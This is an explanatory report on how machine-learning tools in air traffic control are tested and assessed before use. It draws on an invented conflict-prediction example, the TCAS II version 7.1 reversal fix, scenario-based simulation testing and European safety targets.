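# Simulation testing of machine learning in air traffic control before operational use

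## Air traffic control, its machine-learning tools and the route of a change into service

Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving, on the ground and in the air. Controllers follow flights on radar and other surveillance displays and give pilots mandatory instructions, mostly by radio. Machine-learning software, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to recorded data rather than from rules written by a programmer, is used mainly to predict when a flight will leave, which route it will actually fly and how long it will take to cover the last few miles to the runway. When an incident or near miss exposes a weakness in software already in service, engineers alter the program or retrain the model, and the organisation that runs the airspace must decide whether the new version is safe enough for controllers to use. Because trying an unproven version on live traffic would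 put passengers at risk, much of the evidence has to come from simulation.

### Separation, sectors and barriers

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports, during climb, cruise and descent. Each controller, or pair of controllers, manages one block of airspace, called a sector. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* gives sector sizes from a few cubic miles at the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. When two people share a sector, the planning controller works out how flights should enter and leave it, and the tactical controller talks to the pilots.

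The separation minimum is the least distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one of the two is required, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher. When a pair has neither, controllers call it a loss of separation, which rarely results in a collision.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that NATS, the main British air traffic service company, teaches its trainees. Trainees must *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more of them. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another, a controller who clears it to do so straight away is relying on it to climb fast enough. Clearing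 it only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft keeps the two apart even if the pilot is slow or the radio fails. Trainees also learn to coordinate with neighbouring sectors by agreeing where and at what level each flight will cross the border, and to keep to those agreements.

A barrier is a person, procedure or system that can stop an error from becoming an accident. The barriers in en-route control act at different times before a possible collision. Flow managers act hours ahead, limiting the number of aircraft that will reach a sector so that its controllers can cope. The planning controller looks for pairs of flights on conflicting paths minutes ahead, often with a tool for medium-term conflict detection. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes an early version that calculates trajectories from flight plans, aircraft performance and weather, updates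 them as the flights progress, and notifies the planning controller of any conflicting pair. The tactical controller then watches the traffic and resolves any remaining conflicts.

The short-term conflict alert, a program that checks surveillance tracks for imminent conflicts, backs up the controllers. Ground alerts of this kind give up to two minutes' warning, according to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, and the controller must assess the situation at once and act. The alerts are hard to tune because settings that catch every real conflict in time also tend to produce false alerts. The last safeguard is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the cockpit, which sends instructions to climb or descend straight to the pilots, without the controller's involvement.

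Two minutes is a short time at airliner speeds. Two airliners that meet head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, or 5 miles in 20 seconds. The barriers also depend on one another, because the conflict-detection tool and the short-term alert both work only if a controller notices, decides and speaks in time. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that the tower controllers saw warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to notify both aircraft. A tool can also make the person using it less alert. "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard," the pilot and instructor Shem Malmquist told the magazine.

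### The tools, from flow planning to instructions

The effect a machine-learning tool can have on aircraft separation depends largely on how many people and checks come between its output and an instruction to a pilot.

Flow planning is the furthest away. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe. Its flow managers need to know how many flights each sector will hold so that they can decide when to open and close sectors. *Deep-learning based reduction of uncertainty in MUAC's operational system* (Belkoura, 2021) describes a project to predict flights' actual routes up to six hours before they reach Maastricht's airspace, because flights often deviate from their filed plans. The centre's learned models predict take-off times and detours around military activity, among other things, according to a keynote presentation by Santurbano. The US Federal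 Aviation Administration's SMART tool belongs in the same group. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that it helps traffic managers with routing and scheduling, while controllers continue to separate the aircraft.

Trajectory prediction for conflict detection covers minutes, and a controller uses it to decide whether two particular aircraft will meet. According to Noskievič and Kraus in *Air traffic control tools assessment*, a predictor needs the flight plan and routes, the forecast wind, temperature and pressure, the layout of the airspace, and performance data for the aircraft type from EUROCONTROL's BADA database. Climbs and descents are the difficult part because their rate depends heavily on the aircraft's weight and the speed its crew chooses, and the ground system often has neither figure. A machine-learning model can instead estimate the rate from past flights.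 SESAR JU's *Big data contributes to more precise trajectory prediction* describes a candidate system that brings machine learning into trajectory prediction, alongside conflict detection for planning and tactical controllers.

Spacing tools are closer still, because they output the gap between two aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore and the research laboratory MITRE Asia Pacific Singapore are developing one for departures. As the first aircraft takes off, the tool computes how long the second must wait, and a clock in the tower counts down the time. The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services* gives 49 combinations of aircraft type, with gaps from 60 to 180 seconds. An Airbus A320 behind a Boeing 777 waits at least 100 seconds, and a Boeing 737-300 behind an Airbus A380 waits 160. The gap protects the second aircraft from collision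 and from wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind the first. Controllers currently work out the gap themselves, and a 2020 study found that in Singapore they may leave slightly more than the minimum. The tool would increase runway capacity by reducing that surplus, which has also served as a safety margin.

For arrivals, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, explain how a learned spacing tool can keep such a margin on purpose. One model predicts the average behaviour, for instance the time an aircraft needs to fly the last stretch to the runway. A second model adds a buffer. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for a flight with input variables $x$ (the quantities that the model reads), $b(x)$ the buffer and $y$ the true value, the tool makes an error when

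$$f(x) + b(x) < y,$$

and the designers choose the share of errors that they will accept. For a share of 2%, the buffer model aims at the 98th percentile of the amount by which the first model falls short.

They then check the error share separately for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind band. Where the data don't show that the share is low enough, the tool falls back on a cautious rule, and for a very rare type it assumes the worst behaviour in that type's wake category. The separate checks matter because an average can hide frequent errors in a small group. If one type makes up 1 flight in 200 and the tool fails on half of them, the overall error share rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. The checks require a lot of data at every site. EUROCONTROL, which builds these models for airports from their own traffic and weather records, lists retraining at each airport as a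 remaining constraint.

Some tools are agents, programs that choose instructions and issue them. In *Automating the Resolution of Flight*, Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed an agent that learns to resolve conflicts by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The German Aerospace Center's digital controller, DIRC, performs selected tasks alongside a human. In simulations, these mixed teams handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. The two agents that Carvell and colleagues tested in Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulated copy of British airspace, use hand-written rules and a numerical search instead of machine learning.

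### Whether any tool already makes the controller's decisions

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in use automates the controller's decisions, and that existing tools find conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do. The first claim still appears to be true. The nearest candidate is ARGOS, which Maastricht is developing. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says that it will propose the best conflict-free solutions and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic, but describes all of this in the future tense. The tools shown at a EUROCONTROL forum in November 2026 forecast delays, balanced demand against capacity or checked whether pilots had read back instructions correctly (Corry, 2026, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*). These sources do not rule out the possibility that a system automating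 the controller's decisions has entered service somewhere without publicity.

The second half is too strong outside en-route control. Heathrow has used an arrival-spacing tool since 2015, and since December 2024 the tool has calculated the gap for each pair of arriving aircraft, as International Airport Review's *intelligent approach delivers on time boost and carbon cuts* describes. That article does not say that the tool involves machine learning. Still, the tool is suggesting what to do when it calculates the gap, even if a controller gives every instruction.

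### Which tools are safety-critical

Whether a human makes the final decision is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a tool needs. A more useful criterion is whether the tool's failure could lead to a loss of separation, with the remaining barriers as they are. De Petris and colleagues distinguish safety-critical applications from "decision-support solutions", and for their own purposes define the former as those that must keep to a fixed error rate across all conditions. That is a sensible design requirement, but it applies only after someone has decided that the tool is critical. The two categories can also overlap, since a conflict predictor is decision support and is dangerous when wrong.

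"As they are" excludes barriers that are only documented or planned. It also means considering how the controller works with the tool after six months of reliable service. TCAS hardly counts in the answer because its purpose is to prevent collisions, and by the time it issues a climb instruction, the aircraft have usually lost minimum separation or are about to lose it.

| Tool | First effect of a wrong output | What still stands before a loss of separation | Safety-critical? |
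| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow forecast | Too many aircraft head for a sector | Live traffic counts, limits on entry, both controllers, conflict detection, short-term alert | Normally no |
| Conflict prediction | A warning comes late or never | The controller's own scan, short-term alert | Yes |
| Departure or arrival spacing | The controller applies too small a gap | The controller's judgement, radar monitoring | Yes |
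| Agent that issues instructions | An aircraft flies an unsafe clearance | A supervising controller, short-term alert | Yes |

The first row is qualified with "normally" because a bad flow forecast can contribute indirectly to a loss of separation, since an overloaded controller misses things. The answer would change to yes if a centre merged two sectors under one controller based on the forecast alone and nobody watched the live count. The test applies to a particular use of the software, so the same trajectory predictor can get one answer when it feeds sector counts and another when it feeds conflict warnings.

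### The stages of a change, and an invented example

A change is any alteration to the software or the learned model that needs assessment before use, and it passes through seven stages. The first is a report of an occurrence, which is an incident, near miss or malfunction in the safety log. Engineers then design the change, and the organisation sets a safety target for it. The fourth stage is simulation, much of it fast-time, which means it runs faster than the clock and without people. Some of this simulation is replay, in which recorded aircraft do not react to the software's output, and some is closed-loop, in which aircraft do react. Controllers then try the new version in real-time simulation, which runs at the speed of the clock. The sixth stage is shadow running, in which the software receives live data but its output does not affect traffic. Finally, the change is introduced gradually,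 for example one sector at a time, and by then the evidence should form a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Real projects follow much of this order. For example, SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports one fast-time simulation, several real-time simulations and a shadow trial for a set of conflict-detection aids.

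This report uses one example throughout, and its details and numbers are invented. A control centre uses a machine-learning tool to predict conflicts between aircraft. For one aircraft type, Type T, the model predicts a descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute, but the aircraft actually descends at 2,000. A controller clears a Type T to descend from 39,000 feet to 28,000. Another aircraft is flying level at 31,000 feet on a crossing path, and both will reach the crossing point in four minutes. At airliner speeds, they will be within 5 nautical miles of each other from about half a minute before they reach that point until about half a minute after.

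In reality the Type T will be at 32,000 feet after three and a half minutes, when the pair will lose separation. The tool first predicts that the aircraft will be at 33,600 feet even at the end of the dangerous minute, 2,600 feet clear of the other aircraft, so it gives no warning. Each radar update then shows the aircraft lower than predicted, and the predicted clearance shrinks by 800 feet a minute. After two minutes it falls to 1,000 feet and the tool warns the controller, who has 90 seconds left instead of the three and a half minutes a correct prediction would have given. The short-term conflict alert can already warn 90 seconds ahead, so the tool has added almost no protection.

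The controller turns one aircraft in time and files a report. The engineers propose a retrained model with one new input variable, the rate of descent that the aircraft transmits, so that the prediction can follow the real descent soon after it begins. SESAR JU describes an earlier project that made a similar change, adding the rate of turn and the crew's selected flight level, both transmitted by the aircraft, to the short-term conflict alert. The selected level can reveal a misheard instruction before the aircraft starts to climb or descend.

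But retraining on Type T refits the whole model, so the predictions for every other aircraft type may change too, including those that the old version got right. The tool will also depend on a value that some aircraft may transmit wrongly or not at all.

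## From incident reports to a change in the software

The controller's report about the Type T goes into a safety log, which the organisation keeps partly because the law requires it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) governs how aviation organisations report, analyse and follow up occurrences. A second regulation, from 2015, lists the occurrences that people must report, according to *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Once a service provider learns of an occurrence, it must send the details to its national authority as soon as possible and within 72 hours, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*. It must also run a voluntary system for events that the mandatory one may not capture and for anything else that a reporter sees as a potential hazard. In the Type T event the tool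 warned late but the aircraft stayed apart, so the report may well reach the log only through the voluntary system.

Other entries don't depend on anyone's willingness to write a report. Software can check every pair of surveillance tracks against the separation minimum and log each breach, and technicians record malfunctions such as a server restarting or a radar feed dropping out. Neither would have caught the Type T event, because the two aircraft never lost separation and the prediction software predicted badly without malfunctioning.

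The categories in the log don't help much either. The most common in a 2014 EASA safety review were aircraft entering airspace without permission, deviations from a clearance, infringements of the separation minimum, runway incursions and inadequate separation. None of these indicates that a software tool was involved, so somebody has to read the individual entry and find out what the tool was displaying at the time.

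### Grading severity

European organisations grade occurrences with the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT), a scoring method that EUROCONTROL developed. EU guidance takes the method into account so that different organisations classify severity in the same way, according to EASA's *Maintenance of the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2015). For an operational occurrence, the method combines severity with the probability that it will happen again. Severity covers both the risk of collision, which depends on how close the aircraft came and how fast they were closing, and how much control the controller had over the situation, according to SKYbrary's *Risk Analysis Tool (RAT)*. The elements of control in EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* include the recovery, the airborne safety nets and the pilots' reaction. Technical occurrences get a separate score.

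This method would probably give the Type T event a low severity score, since the controller resolved it in time. The probability of a repeat is high, because the tool will mispredict the next fast descent too. An organisation that ranks its software problems by severity alone would leave this one near the bottom of the list until a controller reacted 30 seconds later and the same error led to a more severe event.

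### From a cause to a fix

Most occurrences have several causes, and each suggests a different repair. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, reconstructs an event from July 2001 in Belgium. One aircraft was level at 28,000 feet and another was climbing to 27,000. The controller asked the climbing crew whether they could climb at 2,000 feet a minute or more if cleared to 29,000. They said no, and he told them to wait, but they climbed towards 29,000. He then gave both crews several instructions. TCAS instructed the climbing crew to climb and the level crew to descend, but the climbing crew descended. The aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically. Possible causes include the wording of the controller's question, the crew's misunderstanding, their response to TCAS, and TCAS itself, which in simulation changed its instruction only one second before the closest point.

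Engineers can test a suspected cause by rerunning the event with only that factor changed. If they replace the Type T's predicted descent rate of 1,200 feet a minute with the real 2,000, the tool warns at once, so the wrong rate explains the late warning. They then have to find out where the 1,200 came from, which could be an error in the training data. An aircraft that descends at 2,000 feet a minute for three minutes and then flies level for two, because a controller stopped its descent, has averaged exactly 1,200. If the training records contain many interrupted descents, the model has learned a rate that reflects how controllers handle this type instead of how fast it descends.

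| Fix | When it fits | Effect on the Type T event | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input variable | The model lacks a quantity that decides the outcome | The prediction follows the real descent soon after it begins | Some aircraft transmit a wrong value or none |
| Relabelled training data | The records taught the model the wrong thing | Level stretches no longer drag the average down | Engineers relabel until the incident comes out right |
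| Added training data | The model has seen too few examples | The average rate for the type improves | Predictions for other types shift |
| Changed alert threshold | Predictions are fair but the margin is thin | The warning comes earlier | More false warnings |
| New function | No existing part of the software does the job | A separate check flags aircraft that descend faster than predicted | Controllers have one more alert to judge |
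| Changed procedure | Software would take too long, or people are the better barrier | Controllers stop the Type T at 32,000 feet until it has passed the crossing traffic | It relies on memory and adds radio calls |

The threshold is the easiest to work out. Since the predicted clearance shrinks by 800 feet a minute, a tool that warned at 1,800 feet instead of 1,000 would alert the controller after one minute instead of two. But it would also warn about every pair of aircraft that correctly crosses 1,000 feet apart, and controllers would soon stop paying attention to it.

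Suppose the recordings show that the labels are correct, that the training set held few Type T flights, and that the real descent rate varies a lot from flight to flight. More Type T data will then correct the tool's average prediction, but it won't help the tool predict which flights will descend fast. The transmitted descent rate will help with that once the descent has begun, so the engineers in the example both retrain on Type T data and add the transmitted rate as an input. The changed procedure needs no retraining, so it can protect traffic while the tests continue.

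### The TCAS II version 7.1 case

No air navigation provider appears to have published an account in 2025 or 2026 of feeding incident data into a learned control tool, though unpublished work may exist. Safety analysts do use AI to study the incident data itself, but this does not change what a controller's own tools do. Dubois, in *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis*, reports that the two regulators and the airline association use it to detect trends in incident reports. TravelPulse's *FAA Partners With AI Firms to Enhance Air Traffic Control Safety* describes the software company Palantir's work on a tool that finds problems with take-offs and landings. Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls*, citing Politico, reports that the head of the US accident investigation board watched AI search the national airspace live for "hot spots".

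TCAS, an airborne system, is a much better documented case. Engineers wrote its rules by hand instead of using machine learning, but the engineers who repaired it had the same problem as those in the Type T example, a weakness that rarely appeared, and they published their numbers.

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. This fails if one crew does the opposite, so version 7.0, completed in 2000, could reverse its instructions partway through such an encounter. In early 2000, EUROCONTROL's EMOTION-7 project used analysis and simulation to predict that some reversals would come late or not at all (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008, *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*).

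The dangerous pattern begins when two aircraft converge at the same level. The controller notices late and tells one crew to descend, just as TCAS instructs that crew to climb and the other to descend. If the first crew obeys the controller, both aircraft go down together. TCAS then needs to reverse its instructions, but version 7.0 would not do so while the converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). Each unit also projected its own aircraft's path as if the crew were following its instruction, so it could keep projecting a climb for an aircraft that was descending.

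The project drafted a first fix in 2000. It also ran simulations on about 600,000 flight hours of French radar recordings and estimated that French airspace alone would see one encounter leading to a reversal every two months. In January 2001 two aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan, which Chabert counts as an instance of the flaw.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west were both at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in Germany. The controller gave the Tupolev's crew a late instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. As they started down, TCAS instructed them to climb, but they kept descending. The 757's crew received the matching TCAS instruction to descend and followed it, and then a second one to descend faster. The controller had heard no acknowledgement from the Tupolev, so he repeated his instruction. Its crew acknowledged and descended faster, although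 TCAS was by then instructing them to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. Neither TCAS unit had reversed its instruction, because the two aircraft stayed at almost the same height throughout the descent. Chabert concluded that TCAS had worked to its specification and that the fix could have made a reversal possible had it been in place.

**How often it happened.** The EMOTION-7 monitoring rested on close cooperation with British Airways and Airbus Transport International, according to EUROCONTROL. The key estimate came from one major European airline. It flew 30,190 hours a month within Europe and met the flaw twice between April 2001 and May 2002. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, turn this into a rate:

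$$\frac{2}{14 \times 30{,}190} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

Based on the miss distances in the known incidents, the estimated chance that such an event ends in a collision is $4.6 \times 10^{-3}$. Multiplying this by the event rate gives $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions per flight hour, or about one every four years over Europe's 12.5 million annual flight hours. This estimate is very uncertain because the event rate is based on only two events. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ per flight hour, which corresponds to between one collision every 30 years and one a year.

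The first fix helped in only half of the cases and made matters worse in one class of encounters from a model of US airspace. A second project, from May 2003 to May 2004, produced a revised version that checks whether its own aircraft is moving in the instructed direction. If not, it projects the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of assuming that the crew will comply. The revised version also relaxes the 100-foot rule.

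Several teams then simulated the old and revised logic on encounter models, which generate artificial close encounters from traffic statistics. MITRE, a US research organisation, ran 1,086,000 encounters per test, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran between 250,000 and 1,140,000. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table, from Zeitlin and colleagues, shows the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS as a percentage of the number without it, when one of the two crews does not respond to TCAS instructions.

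| Team | Encounter model | Version 7.0 | Revised logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE | US | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | European | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | International standard | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team | US-like | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team | International standard | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| European team | Built around the flaw | 15.9% | 7.2% |

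The fix lowers the risk in every row, but the absolute figures are hard to trust. With the international model, Lincoln Laboratory found nearly four times as much remaining risk as the European team did for the same version of TCAS. The relative improvements are closer, at 24% and 36%. The last row shows the largest improvement, partly because its model, built by the team that proposed the fix, has a high concentration of the encounters that the fix addresses.

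If every crew always followed TCAS, upgrading would be slightly more dangerous than keeping version 7.0. The upgrade is safer when compliance is below about 99%, and crews in European airspace followed roughly 80% of instructions. Separately from the simulations, engineers reviewed the proposed code by hand and found a few significant logical errors.

While the work went on, airlines discovered a second weakness. TCAS often issued the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant reducing it, but in close to 5% of cases crews increased it by mistake. In 2003 an Airbus A320 over France was climbing at about 3,300 feet a minute when TCAS issued an instruction to reduce the climb to 1,000. The crew increased it to more than 6,000 and overshot their level by 1,200 feet. Better training reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them, so version 7.1 replaced the message with "Level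 off, level off". Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two flaws together would cause one collision every three years in Europe, more than 25 times the tolerable rate, and that version 7.1 would reduce this to one every 12 years.

The American and European standards bodies approved version 7.1 in June and September 2008, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*. The EU published its mandate in December 2011, with deadlines of March 2012 for new aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. The deadline for existing aircraft came nearly 16 years after the flaw was first predicted, almost 15 years after Yaizu and more than 13 years after Überlingen. The worldwide deadlines were later, in January 2014 and January 2017, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin No. 14* (2012). The consolidated EU rule (European Union, 2025) also accepts a newer system, ACAS Xa.

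No two airliners collided over Europe between Überlingen and March 2012, when the first deadline fell. At the estimated rate of one collision every three years, about three would have been expected, and the chance of none would have been around 5%. Europe may have been lucky, or crews may have followed TCAS more faithfully after the accident. It is also quite possible that the estimate was too high, since it was based on so few events.

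### What the log leaves out

At the estimated rate, the reversal flaw would have occurred about 59 times a year in Europe. Even at the low end of the interval, it would have occurred seven times a year, or 35 times in five years. European monitoring found eight cases in about that time. The monitoring covered only part of the traffic, so failure to report can't explain the whole gap. But Chabert and Drévillon write that these severe incidents were found only when people were tracking them, and Zeitlin and colleagues found the same pattern wherever a monitoring programme was running.

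Crews can report an instruction they heard, but they can't hear a reversal that was never issued. The controller in the Type T event has the same difficulty. The controller might report a late warning, an aircraft that came down quickly, or only the turn that solved the problem, but almost certainly won't report the figure of 1,200 feet a minute, having never seen it.

People are also unlikely to report their own slow reactions. Since 1994, a sensor at MIT Lincoln Laboratory has recorded TCAS instructions and aircraft movements around Boston. In the recordings, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction. The designers of version 7.0 had assumed that pilots responded much better than this, and an engineer relying only on pilots' reports would have assumed the same.

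The incident log contains too few severe cases to train a model on, and it omits the successes that would balance them. Suppose that 20 Type T aircraft a day descend through the centre's airspace. In a year the tool predicts 7,300 descents, many of them badly. A bad prediction causes trouble only if another aircraft crosses at the wrong height and time, and even then an alert controller may notice the fast descent, turn one aircraft early and not report it. The log ends up with a single entry. The surveillance recordings hold all 7,300 descents, and engineers can compare each one with the tool's prediction. The recordings are therefore much better for measuring the size of the error than the log, which is still useful for finding where to look.

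The recordings also have a bias that can mislead a machine learning model. When a controller resolves a conflict, the recording shows an aircraft turning away. A model trained on many such flights can learn that aircraft on conflicting paths usually turn, and then predict that the next one will too. It would give no warning because controllers had resolved similar conflicts in the past. Engineers have to mark the flights in which a controller intervened, and either leave them out or cut the recordings off at the moment of the instruction.

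### One incident, many scenarios

The engineers will replay the Type T event with the new version, and if it still warns late, the change has failed. A timely warning is only weak evidence that the change works, because they chose and tuned it using this event. A crude rule that warned whenever a Type T left 39,000 feet would also pass. If the flight is in its training data, a learned model may pass by reproducing that one descent from memory, without predicting any other descent better.

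The first TCAS fix helped in only half of the cases because it kept the rule that only the unit with the lower electronic address could start a reversal. Each aircraft's address is fixed, so a test on a single incident would have shown the fix succeeding or failing depending on which aircraft had the lower address. Running the same incident again with the two addresses swapped exposes the weakness in minutes.

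Chabert describes a more general way of doing this. His team created new encounters by slightly changing the vertical speed, ground speed, altitude and other quantities in known ones, both real and theoretical. They kept only those in which the aircraft passed within 200 feet of each other vertically, which gave them many more examples of the flaw. Encounters that already go badly can't show whether a software change worsens those that used to go well, so the team looked for such side effects separately, on more than 1,000 encounters extracted from European radar recordings.

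For the Type T, the engineers start by writing down the quantities that define the event. Let the descending aircraft start $H$ feet above the level of the other one and descend at a steady rate $r$. Let the two be within 5 nautical miles of each other from time $t_1$ to time $t_2$. If the descending aircraft doesn't level off near the other one, they lose separation when

$$\frac{H - 1000}{t_2} < r < \frac{H + 1000}{t_1}.$$

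In the incident, $H$ is 8,000 feet and the dangerous minute runs from 3.5 to 4.5 minutes, so any descent rate between about 1,560 and 2,570 feet a minute leads to a loss of separation. At a slower rate, the Type T is still safely above the other aircraft when their paths cross, and at a faster rate it is already safely below. At 1,500 feet a minute, it clears the other aircraft by 1,250 feet. The tool should warn inside this range and not outside it. The original event, at 2,000 feet a minute, is near the middle of the range, but the most informative scenarios lie near the two edges.

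The engineers can now vary all the conditions together. They might use 21 descent rates from 1,000 to 3,000 feet a minute, four levels for the other aircraft, six crossing angles and five delays before the crew starts down. Since the new version depends on the transmitted descent rate, they also run each case with that value correct, wrong and missing, which makes 7,560 scenarios in total. They use a year of recorded Type T descents to check whether the ranges are realistic, and it is sensible to extend the ranges somewhat beyond the recorded values.

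Some of the scenarios must be hidden from the engineers until the design is finished. It is better to hold back whole blocks, such as every scenario with the other aircraft at a particular level or every one with a particular crossing angle, than to pick a fifth of the scenarios at random. A random fifth would be a weak test, because the engineers would already have worked on cases at 1,800 and 2,000 feet a minute that closely resemble a held-back case at 1,900. The same applies to real flights. The engineers could set aside all Type T descents by one airline and everything recorded after a certain date, and keep those flights out of the retraining data. The original incident should be part of the material that the engineers may use.

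A separate team should keep the held-back part and run it once. If the new version fails and the engineers study the failures to repair it, those scenarios have become part of the design work, and the team needs new ones. This happened with TCAS. The US encounters that exposed flaws in the first fix were a real test of it, but the designers then revised the logic with those encounters in mind, so the new version's success on all of them showed that they had repaired a known fault. The later simulations by MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory were stronger evidence because neither organization had proposed the fix.

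Even a perfect score on the held-back scenarios doesn't give a failure rate per flight hour, because the engineers deliberately included fast descents, awkward angles and missing data more often than they occur in real traffic. To estimate the risk, they have to weight each scenario by its frequency in real traffic, but the recordings may contain no examples of the rarest combinations.

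## How safe the change must be, and how much testing could prove it

Once engineers can turn test results into a failure rate, they need a limit to compare it with. The usual European starting point is EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4. It sets a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour to which air traffic management contributes directly, meaning that the accident would not have happened without the air traffic management event. Over Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year, the traffic figure from the TCAS studies, that is about one such accident every five years.

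ESARR 4 no longer has the legal standing it once had in the EU, because the 2011 regulation that incorporated it ceased to apply in 2020, according to SKYbrary's *ESARR4* (2022). The replacement is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), under which each air traffic service provider sets safety criteria for each change. The guidance in EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) lets the provider express these criteria as a level of risk, as a measurable proxy for risk, or relative to the safety of the existing system. EUROCONTROL's member states are separately obliged to implement the ESARRs, according to SKYbrary's *Transposition of ESARRs into European Community Law* (2022), and states and providers use the 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ figure when they define their own targets, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels*. The figure is therefore a reasonable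 starting point, but a centre should find out early whether its national authority expects a different one.

Safety targets also differ in what they cover. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a EUROCONTROL guide, cites a target from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ over three dimensions. ICAO's figure covers only en-route mid-air collisions and includes causes outside air traffic management, so it is a different target despite the similar number.

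### From the European figure to one tool

The European figure applies to air traffic management as a whole. EUROCONTROL warned that nobody should apply it directly to a single hazard, and left open how to divide it. Several air navigation providers that drew up a joint scheme, which *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* describes, assumed 100 hazards per air traffic services unit. Equal shares would then be 1% each. If late or missing conflict warnings get 1%, they may cause

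$$0.01 \times 1.55 \times 10^{-8} = 1.55 \times 10^{-10} \text{ accidents per flight hour.}$$

Giving all 100 hazards equal shares is arbitrary, and a missed conflict is probably worse than most of the other 99. But raising its share from 1% to 2% would only double the tolerance, and other numbers in the calculation are uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

Next, the engineers have to define a miss. Since the short-term conflict alert gives up to two minutes' warning, a sensible definition is any conflict for which the tool fails to warn at least two minutes before separation is lost. The Type T event then counts as a miss, because the tool warned with only 90 seconds left. If the engineers define a miss after the tests, they will be tempted to choose a definition that the new version passes.

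Most misses don't end in an accident, because the controller sees the conflict anyway, or the short-term alert works, or TCAS does, or the aircraft happen to pass each other without touching. Suppose that the controller overlooks 1 miss in 100, and that the short-term alert, TCAS and luck each then fail 1 time in 10. All four fail together with probability 10⁻⁵, so the tool may miss

$$\frac{1.55 \times 10^{-10}}{10^{-5}} = 1.55 \times 10^{-5} \text{ warnings per flight hour,}$$

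or one in about 64,500 flight hours. A sector that held 15 aircraft day and night would see one every six months.

The centre may also want targets for less severe outcomes, since those are easier to count. EUROCONTROL's *TLS Apportionment Method* calls a table of the highest tolerable frequency for each severity a risk classification scheme. ESARR 4 has one, but it gives a number only for accidents, because the incident data for the other classes did not yet exist. The joint scheme adds a number for serious incidents, allowing them 1,000 times as often as accidents. For the Type T hazard, the target for serious incidents is therefore 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Serious incidents include those in which aircraft come within half the separation minimum and neither the crew nor the controller has the situation fully under control.

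A provider can also set criteria for a proxy measure instead of using absolute numbers. EASA gives the example of a tower that replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones. Nobody can work out how many accidents that would cause or prevent, so the criteria are that controllers should not spend significantly more time looking down and that the share of wrongly allocated departure routes should fall by more than 20%. A proxy must be measurable and have a justified causal link to harm. For the conflict tool, the share of conflicts with at least two minutes' warning would qualify.

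The other option, "no worse than the existing system", depends on the existing system being acceptably safe, and the controller's report is a reason to doubt that. A new version could match the old one exactly and still have the Type T problem.

### How the target depends on the barriers

The tool's target changes when the people around it work differently. Suppose that after a year of good service, controllers scan the traffic less carefully and catch 90 of every 100 misses instead of 99. Ten times as many misses now get past them, so the probability that every barrier fails rises to 10⁻⁴ and the tolerance falls to 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, even though the software is the same. The controllers will probably not notice the decline, because they still catch nine misses in ten.

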